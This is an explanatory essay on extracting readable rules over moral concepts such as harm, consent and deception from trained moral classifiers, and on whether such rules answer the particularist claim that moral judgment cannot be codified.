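# Rules Stated over Moral Concepts: Concept-Based Extraction and the Claim That Moral Judgment Cannot Be Codified

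## From rules over words and pixels to rules over moral concepts

A moral classifier is a program that takes a description of an act and returns a verdict on it, such as "wrong" or "permissible". Developers usually train one on thousands of cases that people have already judged. The result is typically a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can read reasons directly from those numbers. Concept-based extraction is the attempt to restate what such a classifier does as a few rules whose conditions are concepts people already use in moral arguments, such as harm, consent and deception. This bears on an old dispute in moral philosophy, because many particularists, who distrust moral principles, hold that no set of rules captures what a good moral judge knows.

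### Extracting rules from a trained model

Rule extraction is older than deep learning. The common approach is to build a surrogate, a small readable model such as a decision tree or a list of if-then statements, that imitates the large one. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) describes the procedure, which is to run the large model over a set of cases and fit the small model to the large model's labels instead of the true ones. Researchers then measure fidelity, roughly how often the two models agree. Fidelity does not measure whether the rules are right, so rules that perfectly copy a bigoted classifier have perfect fidelity.

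TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in the mid-1990s, is an early and much-cited method. As *CORTEX* (2025) describes it, TREPAN grows a decision tree by querying the trained network and learning from its outputs. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) classes such methods as "pedagogical", because they approximate the network from its inputs and outputs, and contrasts them with "decompositional" methods, which derive rules from the network's internal weights. Decompositional methods typically work only on very small networks, so pedagogical methods are the practical choice for large ones.

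Rules that imitate a model's outputs may not reflect how the model produces them, though. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) separates agreement on outputs from internal fidelity, meaning that the rules follow the process the model uses, and notes that internal fidelity is hard to assess. For example, a rule about consent could match every verdict of a classifier that actually reacts to any mention of a hospital form.

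### Why words and pixels are the wrong material

The easiest conditions to use in a rule are the raw inputs, and for some tasks they work well enough. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018) extracted if-then-else rules over words from a network that sorted texts into four topics, including space, electronics and cryptography. The rules reproduced the network's output with an F-score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.80. Many of them make sense to a reader because a text's topic shows in its vocabulary, although function words such as auxiliaries also mattered.

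Moral verdicts are different. Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021), in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, collected about 1.26 million comments from a forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each comment opens with a label giving the commenter's verdict. The words most tied to negative verdicts include "you", "because", "petty", "daughter" and "jesus". Those most tied to positive verdicts are mostly function words, but the top fifty include the names of several Ivy League universities, because many posters ask whether it was wrong to attend one of these schools when a relative or partner had not got in.

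As a rule, that becomes "if the comment mentions Yale, the verdict is positive". The rule may well hold in the data, but it leaves out whatever moral thought lies behind those verdicts, perhaps that nobody has to give up a college place for a disappointed brother. It would also give a positive verdict to someone who had bribed Yale's admissions office. And it would stop working if the forum's users lost interest in college admissions, even though nothing about morality had changed.

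Word counts are not even especially good predictors here. A classifier built on them reached 72% accuracy, against 89% for a fine-tuned neural language model, and on the forum's own label counts a program that always answered "positive" would be right about 64% of the time. (Both classifiers predict what the commenter thought, which is some way from predicting whether the act was wrong.)

Restricting the rules to moral words does not solve this problem. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) used a dictionary of morality-indicating words to find passages that press a moral demand, but the results still needed manual sorting because the dictionary also matched passages that make no such demand, such as one describing research on child poverty. Adding more rules creates a different problem. *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints* (2021) warns that with sparse data of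 this kind, a faithful surrogate may need so many rules that users again cannot understand it.

Pixels are worse than words for explaining a model's decisions to people. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with captions printed in them. A network could rely on the picture or the caption, and they checked which it used by removing the captions. They then showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification, and asked how much the picture and the caption had each mattered. People answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

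### Putting concepts in between

The remedy is to change what the rules range over. Call the raw case x, for instance a paragraph describing a medical experiment. A detector g reads x and returns a short list of concept values c: harm yes, consent no, deception no. A rule f takes that list and returns the verdict y. The whole classifier is then

y = f(g(x)),

and the verdict depends on the case only through the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses nearly the same vocabulary, with "concept detectors" feeding a "front-end model".

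Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, write the structure as a product of two probabilities, P(C | X) for the concepts given the case and P(Y | C) for the verdict given the concepts. Checking a rule over three yes-or-no concepts completely means going through eight combinations, compared with 2^100, or about 10^30, for a rule over a hundred black-or-white pixels. The product assumes that once the concepts are known, nothing else in the case bears on the verdict. If that assumption fails, the detector's scores may carry extra information about the verdict, which Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, call leakage.

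The structure does not require f to be readable, and in some well-known systems f is a second neural network. A concept-level rule requires both concepts that people use and an f short enough to state.

### Building the concepts in, or finding them afterwards

One way to get the concepts is to train the model on them from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, which gave it its current name. They resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match human labels for its concept. They predicted the severity of arthritis from ten clinical concepts in knee x-rays, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They also classified bird photographs into 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

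They compared three training schemes. An independent bottleneck learns f from the true concept labels and g separately; a sequential one learns g first and then trains f on g's predictions; a joint one trains both together, with a weight λ that sets how much errors on the concepts count relative to errors on the final answer. The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On x-rays the joint model's error was 0.418, slightly better than a standard network's 0.441, and on birds it misclassified 19.9% of pictures, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

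The design is attractive because a person can intervene. If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" is a flaw in the image, she can correct that one value and see how the prediction changes. In simulated tests, correcting two concepts cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But naming a unit after a concept does not by itself guarantee that correcting its value will improve the prediction. When Koh and colleagues set λ very low, replacing the model's concept values with the true ones made its x-ray predictions slightly worse.

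Koh and colleagues thought concept bottleneck models were most promising where experts already use a standard set of concepts to define the answer, as radiologists do when they grade arthritis by bone spurs and joint space. There is no such standard set for wrongness, so a bottleneck model of moral judgment has to start with a list of concepts that people could dispute.

The other way is to look for concepts inside a network that already works. Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for this purpose. Suppose someone wants to know whether stripes influence a network's label "zebra". They collect pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures, pass both through the network, and record the activations, which are the numbers that one layer produces for each picture. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation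 vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

For each zebra picture, they then calculate whether a tiny step along the arrow would raise the network's score for "zebra". They measure the concept's influence by the share of pictures for which it would. Because even a random set of pictures yields some arrow, they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its influence differs reliably from one half. For a moral classifier, passages that describe deception would replace the pictures of striped things.

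This route needs far fewer labels (30 pictures per concept sufficed in one test) and no retraining. It measures influence rather than producing a rule, but its readings can serve as inputs to f, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists such post-hoc bottlenecks as one way to avoid labelling every example. But the readings are less reliable than those of a trained bottleneck model. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on a standard network, the average error on the x-ray concepts was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for a bottleneck model. They add that even with a good probe, it is unclear how to change one concept inside the network without disturbing others.

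Recent work on language models gives reasons for both hope and suspicion. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separable internal directions for different moral foundations, which are broad categories such as care and fairness, and tests their effect on moral judgments by intervening on them. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, ran a control that earlier studies mostly lacked. They gave 14 models phrases about moral matters and phrases about manners, prudence, taste or evidence, each with and without the word "morally" at the end. The internal features they had located by comparing moral with neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally" and much less to what the phrase was about. The models did hold information about which kind of standard was at stake, so the concept was present, but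 the obvious search had found a cue word instead, repeating the Yale problem among the models' internal features.

The two routes can also be combined. The method in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) extracts candidate concepts from a trained image network, names them, uses a model to label pictures with them, and then trains a concept bottleneck on those labels.

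### Language models as detectors

Human labels were the expensive part, and language models took over the work in stages. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, had GPT-3 write the candidate concepts for image classification, so that no expert had to list them. Text Bottleneck Models, from 2024, went further and had GPT-4 read each text and assign the concept values, which a simple linear predictor then used. That took several queries per text, and *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the cost limited the tests to about 250 samples per dataset. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) came closer to moral concepts, using adjectives scored by language models to recognise hate speech and replies to it. A concept detector can now be little more than a written definition and a prompt. Wang (2026), in *From Task Supervision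 to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces*, had a language model score customer-service dialogues from 0 to 4 on ten defined dimensions. A simple classifier using those scores identified what the customer wanted with a macro-F1 (an F-score averaged over the categories) of 0.86, against 0.66 for a classifier using weighted word counts, though the test set had only 54 dialogues. The labels vary in reliability from concept to concept, so Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, attach a measure of uncertainty to each.

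A system called COMETH applies the two-step structure to moral judgment. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about acts in 300 short scenarios, covering euthanasia, killing to protect someone, two kinds of lying, theft and illegal protest. A language model coded each scenario for yes-or-no features, and a transparent model learned a weight for each feature. In the euthanasia cases, the feature "explicit consent only" pushed the prediction towards "support". COMETH matched the majority judgment about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for the same language models when asked directly. That baseline is weak, since random guessing among three answers would score a third, and COMETH had the advantage of learning from survey answers. Still, readers can debate the weight given to consent in a way they could not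 debate a weight on "Yale".

### An invented example

One invented example will serve from here on. Imagine a collection of medical research cases. For each case a detector, which may be a trained model, a prompt or a person, records whether there was harm (H), consent (C) and deception (D). The extracted rule is:

**Wrong if D, or if H and not C.** Otherwise permissible.

Of the eight possible combinations, five come out wrong and three permissible. Four invented cases show how it works.

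| Case | H | C | D | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who know a drug causes severe nausea agree to take it | yes | yes | no | permissible |
| A doctor draws spinal fluid from ward patients, painfully and without asking | yes | no | no | wrong |
| A laboratory counts blood types in old anonymous samples without asking the donors | no | no | no | permissible |
| Volunteers agree to take a harmless test drug that the researcher calls a vitamin | no | yes | yes | wrong |

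Some readers will object to the last row that people who do not know what they are swallowing have not consented to it. The verdict is the same either way, because D settles the case. In other cases, the verdict depends on what counts as consent. Suppose a patient who cannot afford treatment joins a risky trial because it is the only way to get the drug, and signs the form an hour before surgery. Nobody has lied to her, and she comes to harm. The rule returns "permissible" if her signature counts as consent and "wrong" if it does not, but nothing in the rule determines whether it counts.

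The philosophical distinction between thin and thick concepts helps locate the difficulty. Thin concepts, such as wrong, good and permissible, evaluate with little description. Thick concepts both evaluate and describe. Calling someone courageous, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, praises her and describes her as willing to face risk. The rule's verdict is thin, but it is less clear whether its three conditions are thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* allows that it may be vague even whether "honest" is partly evaluative or purely descriptive. If "consent" only describes, as "signed after reading the risks" does, then the rule leads from facts to a moral verdict. If calling something consent already involves judging that it would be fair to hold the patient to her signature, then whoever uses the rule has made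 part of the moral judgment before applying it.

A short rule that gives the right verdicts may have codified the moral judgment, leaving the detector only facts to find. Or deciding what counts as consent may still require moral judgment that no rule has yet codified.

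## What particularists say rules cannot do, and in which vocabulary

A rule such as "Wrong if D, or if H and not C" counts against particularism only if it does something that particularists said no rule could do. It makes sense to settle what that is before fitting any rule. Otherwise an enthusiast can treat any accurate rule as a refutation, and a particularist can dismiss it as not the kind that was meant.

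Particularists can accept some general statements. Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* gives the example "Murder is always wrong." If "murder" just means wrongful killing, the statement is true but tells nobody which killings are wrong. Particularists can also accept rules of thumb that summarise how past cases turned out. A principle in the disputed sense has to be informative, hold for cases that have not happened, and help explain why an act is wrong by picking out the features that bear on the verdict. By this standard, an extracted rule that fits every case in a collection is so far only a summary of those cases.

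A rule's usefulness also doesn't show that it explains why acts are right or wrong. Väyrynen notes that "Killing is wrong" can be a reliable guide even if what is fundamentally wrong with killing is some narrower feature that not all killings share. A hospital committee might likewise find the three-concept rule a handy checklist even if it explained nothing.

Particularists also differ in how much they deny. Some hold that there are no true moral principles, and others that nobody has good evidence for any. Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, came to defend the weaker claim that moral thought does not depend on principles, even if some happen to be true. An informative rule that explained its verdicts and got new cases right would count against the view that no such rules exist, but Dancy could accept the rule and say that people with good moral judgment never needed it.

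### McDowell's argument against a moral code

John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) is the classic case for the uncodifiability thesis, the claim that no set of rules captures what a good moral judge knows. McDowell starts from the kind person, who can reliably tell when a situation calls for kindness, and he counts this sensitivity as knowledge. It must cover more than feelings, because sometimes the important fact is that one person has a right to something, even though another will be upset. So the kind person has to recognise claims of fairness too and, by the same reasoning, every other sort of moral claim. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single complex ability to see what a situation requires.

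We might naturally expect what such a person knows to fit into a syllogism. A general premise states how one should act ("deceiving volunteers is wrong"), a particular premise states a fact about the case ("calling this drug a vitamin deceives them"), and the verdict follows by deduction. The classifier y = f(g(x)) has the same structure, with the rule f as the general premise, the detector's output g(x) as the particular premise, and y as the verdict.

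This picture works only if someone can write down the general premise, and McDowell thinks nobody can. Following Aristotle, he holds that the best generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part. However much care a person put into writing the rules, following them mechanically would sooner or later give an answer that seemed wrong to that same person. This could happen even if the person's views had not changed, since the code may never have captured them.

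Suppose a researcher tells a delirious volunteer that the lift is broken, to stop him wandering out into traffic. The rule returns "wrong" because this is deception, but most people would disagree. The obvious fix is to add an exception for lies that prevent serious injury. But the amended rule then permits a researcher to lie to volunteers about a drug's dangers so that the trial can finish and spare later patients serious injury. Another amendment could deal with that case. McDowell's claim amounts to saying that amendments will never be enough, because for every f and g that anyone writes down, where g is a detector that needs no moral judgment of its own, there is some case x for which f(g(x)) differs from the good judge's verdict. That case may be different for each f and g, so the claim doesn't require a single counterexample that defeats every code.

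McDowell thinks it should be obvious to "an unprejudiced eye" that moral judgment cannot be codified, and he does not try to prove it. He argues mostly against the prejudice, the idea that anyone who judges consistently must be following a rule that somebody could state. In an example he takes from Wittgenstein, a pupil who has learned to "add 2" continues the series correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, convinced that this is going on in the same way. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both the ordinary understanding of the instruction and the deviant one. McDowell thinks most people continue the series alike because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If even arithmetic relies on that shared sense, a moral judge who relies on it without a formula is not being irrational.

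The argument applies to the conditions of a rule as well as its verdicts. Two people may agree on every detail about the poor patient who signed an hour before surgery and still disagree about whether she consented, until one of them can only say "But don't you see?" A skilful description of the case or a reminder of what the concept is for may persuade the other, but neither compels agreement as a proof does. McDowell adds in a footnote that the terms of any universal formula proposed to settle the matter will raise hard cases of their own. Defining consent as informed and voluntary agreement, for instance, still leaves people to argue about what counts as voluntary.

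McDowell also denies that a good judge works from a fixed ranking of concerns. Someone who skips a party to comfort a friend sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters here, and no ranking set in advance could determine which fact will matter in every situation. The three-concept rule contains such a ranking, because deception settles the verdict whatever else is true of the case.

The part of the argument about Wittgenstein shows at most that people can be consistent without a formula. It cannot show that moral formulas are unavailable, because it applies equally to adding 2, and McDowell agrees that there is a formula for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that a particularism built on this argument would hold wherever people apply concepts or reason, and might not be much of a problem for traditional moral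 theory. The fact that good judges often just see the answer doesn't settle the matter either. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend principles, reply that people can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar may well have rules. This reply matters for rule extraction, which looks for rules in the output of a judge who may never have consulted any.

McKeever and Ridge also argue against the remaining prediction, that the exceptions never run out. Particularists agree that people sometimes know what is right in a particular case. In McKeever and Ridge's view, such knowledge requires sensitivity to whatever could change the verdict, and people with limited minds could not check an endless list of such factors, so the list must be finite. Critics answer that this asks too much of moral knowledge, since a wise person's skill may cover a wide range of cases and still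 fail in utterly novel ones. Väyrynen (2011) observes in *Moral Particularism* that a finite list can still be too long for any human being to think through, so the argument gives some reason to expect a code but no reason to expect a short one.

### Moral and non-moral conditions

A moral code might fail in one vocabulary and succeed in another. Natural vocabulary describes a case without moral terms, in words such as "signature", "dose" or "an hour's notice". A natural-moral principle has conditions in natural vocabulary and a moral conclusion, while an intra-moral principle links one moral concept to another.

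Particularists disagree about principles stated in moral terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists David McNaughton's *Moral Vision* (1988) as denying that any principles give the conditions for applying moral terms in entirely non-moral language. In a 2000 paper, McNaughton and Piers Rawling accepted intra-moral principles such as "that an act is just counts in its favour". Dancy rejects even those in chapter 7 of *Ethics Without Principles* (2004).

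Garrett Cullity ranks particularist positions from weakest to strongest in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002). The weakest says only that no finite list of descriptive conditions fixes the overall verdict. A stronger one adds that no descriptive condition counts the same way in every case. The strongest extends this to thick concepts such as cruelty, so that the cruelty of some acts is no objection to them.

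The three-concept rule can be a natural-moral or an intra-moral principle with the same wording. If the detector identifies consent only by checking for a signature dated after a risk briefing, and uses similar tests for harm and deception, the rule is natural-moral, and its success on new cases would contradict McNaughton's 1988 position. If detecting consent requires judging whether the signature fairly binds the patient, the rule is at least partly intra-moral, and McNaughton and Rawling have no general objection to such principles. So anyone who reports such a rule as evidence also has to report how the detector identifies the concepts.

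Rules also differ in their conclusions. An absolute principle gives the overall verdict on an act, while a contributory principle names something that counts for or against it. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, accepted only contributory principles. He listed several kinds of prima facie duty, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, helping others and not injuring them. Such an act would be a person's actual duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the appointment to help the victims of an accident, but the promise is still a reason to keep the appointment.

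Ross has no formula for weighing one such duty against another. People have to study the situation until they form a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is more pressing. He adds that his rivals, who tell people to produce the most good, also rely on opinion when they compare knowledge with pleasure. Most philosophers class Ross as a generalist, a believer in principles, but he would still reject the extracted rule as it stands. He would accept that harm counts against an experiment but doubt that "H and not C" always settles the matter.

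Margaret Little rejects exceptionless principles but, with Mark Lance, defends looser generalisations that hold under normal or privileged conditions, much as "tigers have stripes" is true even if a few tigers have none. Lying is wrong in this sense, though the generalisation does not apply in a game where deception is part of the fun.

Richard Holton holds that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. On his account, "lying is wrong" means that if an act is a lie, and that's it, then the act is wrong. "That's it" means that, given the facts, no other principle supersedes this one. Gomes (2007), in *Princípios morais, argumentação e particularismo*, objects that this clause involves a vicious circle. At the least, it seems hard to confirm that nothing supersedes a principle without already knowing a good deal about what the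 verdict should be. A concept bottleneck tacitly makes a similar assumption, because it treats its list of concepts as everything that bears on the verdict. Holton's version makes the assumption explicit, as a condition that someone has to check in each case.

### Reasons that change sides

Dancy's main argument rests on holism about reasons, the claim that a feature that counts against an act in one case may count for nothing, or in favour, in another. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, begins with a non-moral example. That a thing looks red is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose someone believes that a drug has made blue things look red to them and red things look blue. That a thing looks red is then a reason for them to believe that it is blue, and is no longer any reason, even an outweighed one, to believe that it is red.

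Reasons for action seem to behave in the same way. Illegality often counts against an act, but it can count in favour if the act protests against a law that interferes in private life. A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but it is less clear what follows from a promise not to keep one's next three promises. Dancy thinks moral concepts vary as well. For example, wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it.

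Roger Crisp, who believes in invariant reasons, replies that the variation is only on the surface. He says lying counts against some acts and not others because only some lies are dishonest, and dishonesty always counts against an act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the particularist's answer that a spy can be too honest and an officer preparing soldiers for battle can be cruel to be kind. Rebecca Stangl takes a position in between, arguing that virtues can count either way but vices always count against an act. If she is right, deception is a safer condition for a rule than considerateness, provided that "deception" names a vice and not merely causing a false belief.

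Holism does not rule out codification, though. The three-concept rule makes the effect of harm depend on context. When there is no deception, harm leads to "wrong" if there is no consent, but makes no difference if there is. In Väyrynen's example of such a principle, the fact that an act promotes pleasure is a reason to do it unless the pleasure is sadistic. Dancy responds that if reasons vary in this way, it would be a "cosmic accident" for them to fit a set of principles. Generalists reply that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness simply is non-malicious pleasure, a principle with that exception is no accident.

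Dancy has another objection to building exceptions into a principle. Suppose a promise gives a reason only if nobody extracted it by force. The absence of force is then an enabling condition, which allows the promise to be a reason but is not itself a reason to keep it. Adding every such condition to the principle would guarantee that there is a reason somewhere in the case, but Dancy sees no need for such a guarantee. He seems right about what a reason is, but his point gives less support to the uncodifiability thesis, because a finite guarantee that never failed would be a large part of what McDowell says nobody can write.

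### A poker bluff and a prison sentence

The rule's own concepts can be put to the same test. A poker player bets heavily on a weak hand so that the others will think it strong. If that is deception, "Wrong if D" condemns it, and hardly anyone would agree. (The rule comes from medical research, but the same problem arises there if volunteers agree in advance that the researchers will mislead them about something.)

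One could reply that the deception does count against the bluff but the players' harmless enjoyment outweighs it. This keeps deception invariant. But on Ross's view, as Väyrynen explains it, an outweighed duty stays in force and may leave something behind, such as regret or a need to compensate. The reply therefore suggests that a poker player who bluffs may owe the other players an apology, which few people believe.

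Another reply is that the detector misapplied the concept. Ross bases the duty not to lie on an implicit promise people make when they enter into conversation. Poker players make no such promise about their hands, so on this account a bluff breaks no duty of that kind, and the detector should perhaps have marked D as "no". A holist will say instead that the bluff is deception, but that the players' agreement to the game disables the deception as a reason against bluffing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that deception may even count in favour of bluffing, because it makes the game more exciting.

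All of these replies treat the bluff as permissible, but each requires a different change. If the detector misapplied the concept, the definition of deception has to change, but the rule can stay the same. If agreement disables deception, the rule needs a new clause, such as "Wrong if D, unless those deceived agreed to it". If enjoyment outweighs the deception, the detector has to report enjoyment too, and someone has to specify how much is enough to outweigh the deception.

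Deserved punishment raises the same difficulty for harm. A prison sentence harms a convicted fraudster, who does not consent to it, so the rule returns "wrong". Ross could say that the harm counts against the sentence but justice outweighs it. That reply is more believable here than in the poker case, since many people regret having to imprison someone who deserves it. A holist could answer that deserved harm does not count against the sentence at all. Or one could say that only undeserved injury is harm in the relevant sense.

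That last reply saves the rule, but the detector then has to distinguish deserved from undeserved harm, and a rule about undeserved harm is no longer a natural-moral principle. If "harm" came to mean wrongful injury, part of the rule would be as empty as "Murder is always wrong".

Cases like these do not settle whether holism is true because, as Väyrynen points out, each side starts from its own view of what the reason in a case is and so can redescribe the other's examples. But the cases do show why the definitions have to come before the test. If the detector may reclassify a bluff or a prison sentence after the rule has given the wrong answer, no case could count against the rule.

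### Why a complete list of facts is not a principle

Both sides accept one exact connection between natural facts and moral verdicts. Moral properties supervene on natural ones, which means that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some natural respect. If calling the drug a vitamin was wrong, it would be wrong again in any world that was the same in every natural detail. So, in principle, one could list every complete natural description under which an act is wrong and join the items with "or". If N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on are those descriptions, the result is:

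For every act x, if x is N₁ or N₂ or N₃ or …, then x is wrong.

This is the supervenience function for wrongness. If there are moral truths, it has no exceptions and needs no moral terms in its conditions, so it might look like the natural-moral principle that McNaughton said could not exist.

Yet both sides generally agree that it is not a principle. It is hugely disjunctive, since every complete description of a wrong act needs an item of its own. Each description also includes facts that have nothing to do with the verdict, such as, in Väyrynen's example, that the act took place east of Hollywood. And the function explains nothing. Zangwill, in *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties*, argues that if an act is bad, some non-moral property makes it bad, as Caligula's pleasure in causing pain perhaps did. The supervenience function includes that property along with everything else and gives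 no sign of which one did the work. (Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that the descriptions must have something in common, or nobody could learn the word "right", but that takes a further argument.)

The agreement matters because a machine can produce something similar. A table that stores every case in a collection with its verdict has perfect fidelity on that collection but no bearing on particularism. A neural network is more impressive, because it is finite and gives verdicts on new cases. But if nobody can tell which features its verdicts depend on, its accuracy alone does not give us a moral principle. A concept-level rule could at least count as evidence, because it is short and names features that people can recognise as relevant.

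### What each position demands

A rule might satisfy one of these demands but not another. In the table, "new cases" means cases not used to choose the concepts or fit the rule. Each demand assumes that the definitions were fixed in advance.

| Position | Rules it denies, and their vocabulary | What a concept-level rule would have to do to count against it |
|---|---|---|
| McDowell | Any code that yields the good judge's verdicts when applied mechanically; new terms only bring new hard cases | Keep matching a good judge on new cases, with conditions that anyone can apply without that judge's sensitivity |
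| Ross | Exceptionless rules for overall duty; he accepts rules about what counts for or against an act | Give the right overall verdict when duties conflict in new ways, with nobody weighing them case by case |
| McNaughton (1988) | Natural-moral principles | Get new cases right after natural definitions have replaced "harm", "consent" and "deception" |
| McNaughton and Rawling (2000) | Natural-moral principles for overall verdicts; they accept some intra-moral principles | Pass the same test in natural vocabulary; success with moral concepts would be compatible with their view |
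| Little (2000) | Exceptionless principles with natural conditions, even about what merely counts for or against an act | Name a natural feature, with a complete list of exceptions, that always counts the same way |
| Holton (2002) | A finite set of principles that explains every moral truth | Belong to a finite set that covers new cases without needing further principles |
| Dancy (2004) | Natural-moral and intra-moral principles, including contributory ones, as something moral thought depends on | Show that a concept such as deception must count the same way in every case, and that sound judgment depends on its doing so |

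## Choosing and defining the concepts: harm, consent and deception

In the invented example, harm, consent and deception were already chosen and defined. A developer with a real collection of cases has to choose the concepts and then define them precisely enough for a detector to use. Moral judgment can enter at both steps.

### Where the list comes from

The concepts can come from a moral theory, such as Bernard Gert's. His *Common Morality* (2004) condensed everyday morality into ten rules. Five forbid causing particular harms: killing, causing pain, disabling, and depriving people of freedom or of pleasure. The other five tell people not to deceive, to keep promises, not to cheat, to obey the law and to do their duty. The list is short and familiar enough for annotators to use. Annotators marked which of Gert's rules each action breaks in MoralChoice, a dataset of 1,367 short scenarios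 with two possible actions each, as Shaw, Hahn and colleagues describe in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026).

Gert's list includes harm and deception but not consent. Consent would have to enter later, when people decide whether breaking a rule is justified. Gert would have them describe the morally relevant features of the violation, then compare what would follow if everyone knew that such violations were allowed with what would follow if everyone knew that they were not. Gert thought it would be disastrous to treat the ten rules as absolute, so the list provides conditions for a rule but no formula for combining them. About half of the MoralChoice scenarios need such a formula because both actions break some rule, as in a choice about whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide.

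Moral foundations theory instead takes its list from psychology, dividing moral judgment into harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. This lets it cover acts that people condemn even when nobody gets hurt, such as eating disapproved food. Consent is missing here too, and the categories are broad. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that the main frameworks in this field come largely from European traditions and seldom from the communities that researchers study.

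A developer can also ask a language model what matters in the cases, which takes little effort and would probably turn up consent. But irrelevant text in a prompt can affect a model's moral judgments. Shaw and colleagues placed short passages with no moral bearing, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral scenarios. In the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, this shifted the probability of choosing a given action by 10% to 21% on average, depending on the model. The evidence is weak here because they tested verdicts rather than lists of concepts, and three of their four models were small. Still, it gives a developer some reason to ask several times, with different surrounding text, before trusting a list.

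A more laborious method uses the mistakes of a simple model to find out which concepts it lacks. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, applied it to the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a driverless car should kill when it could not save everyone. They used about 15 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. Their simple model gave each group a value

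v = Σ uᵢnᵢ + Σ λₘpₘ,

where nᵢ is the number of characters of type i in the group (girls, doctors, dogs and so on) and uᵢ is the weight of that type. The second sum covers principles: pₘ is 1 if principle m applies to the group and 0 if it does not, and λₘ is its strength. At the start there were two principles, a penalty if saving the group meant swerving and a penalty if the group was crossing illegally. The higher one group's value compared with the other's, the more likely people should be to save it.

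They also trained a neural network on the same choices, and then looked for dilemmas where the simple model disagreed with the network instead of with the people. The reason is that

average squared error against the data = average squared error against the truth + noise.

With so many dilemmas, the largest gaps between the network's predictions and the data are mostly due to noise in the data. In the dilemma with the largest gap, 99.4% of 649 people had supposedly chosen to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. The network predicted 17%, and in 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% of people made that choice.

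The disagreements with the network were more useful. Many involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In one of these, 30% of people chose to kill the person. The network predicted 27%. The simple model predicted 70%, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. So Agrawal and colleagues added a principle of saving humans over animals, then one favouring the young, then subtler combinations. After four rounds the simple model predicted 76.8% of choices, up from 75.6% and matching the network.

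The improvement in accuracy is small, but people can read the new features and argue about them. One ugly feature excludes criminals from the model's principle of saving humans. It made the model more accurate, and in a follow-up experiment people saved criminals over dogs 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans over dogs. A feature like this helps predict what people will choose, but a developer who wants rules about what is wrong may have good reason to leave it out.

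The method can find only combinations of the network's inputs. Here those were the characters, the car's lane and the crossing signal, so consent could not have emerged as a feature. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people penalise illegal crossing because those pedestrians have waived their right to protection. Waiver is a moral concept close to consent, but it comes from the researchers' interpretation, since the model includes only the crossing signal.

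### Harm

Under the most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off had nobody done it. This definition contains no moral terms, and it can distinguish between treatments with the same survival rate. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but 10% of those given the second die when they would have recovered untreated, while the first causes no such deaths.

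Their formula measures this difference. Suppose someone does a in circumstances s, with outcome o. Let b be a default action with which to compare a, O(b) the outcome that b would have had, and U a measure of how good things are for the person affected. The harm is

h(a, s, o) = Σ P(O(b) = o′ | a, s, o) × max{0, U(b, s, o′) − U(a, s, o)},

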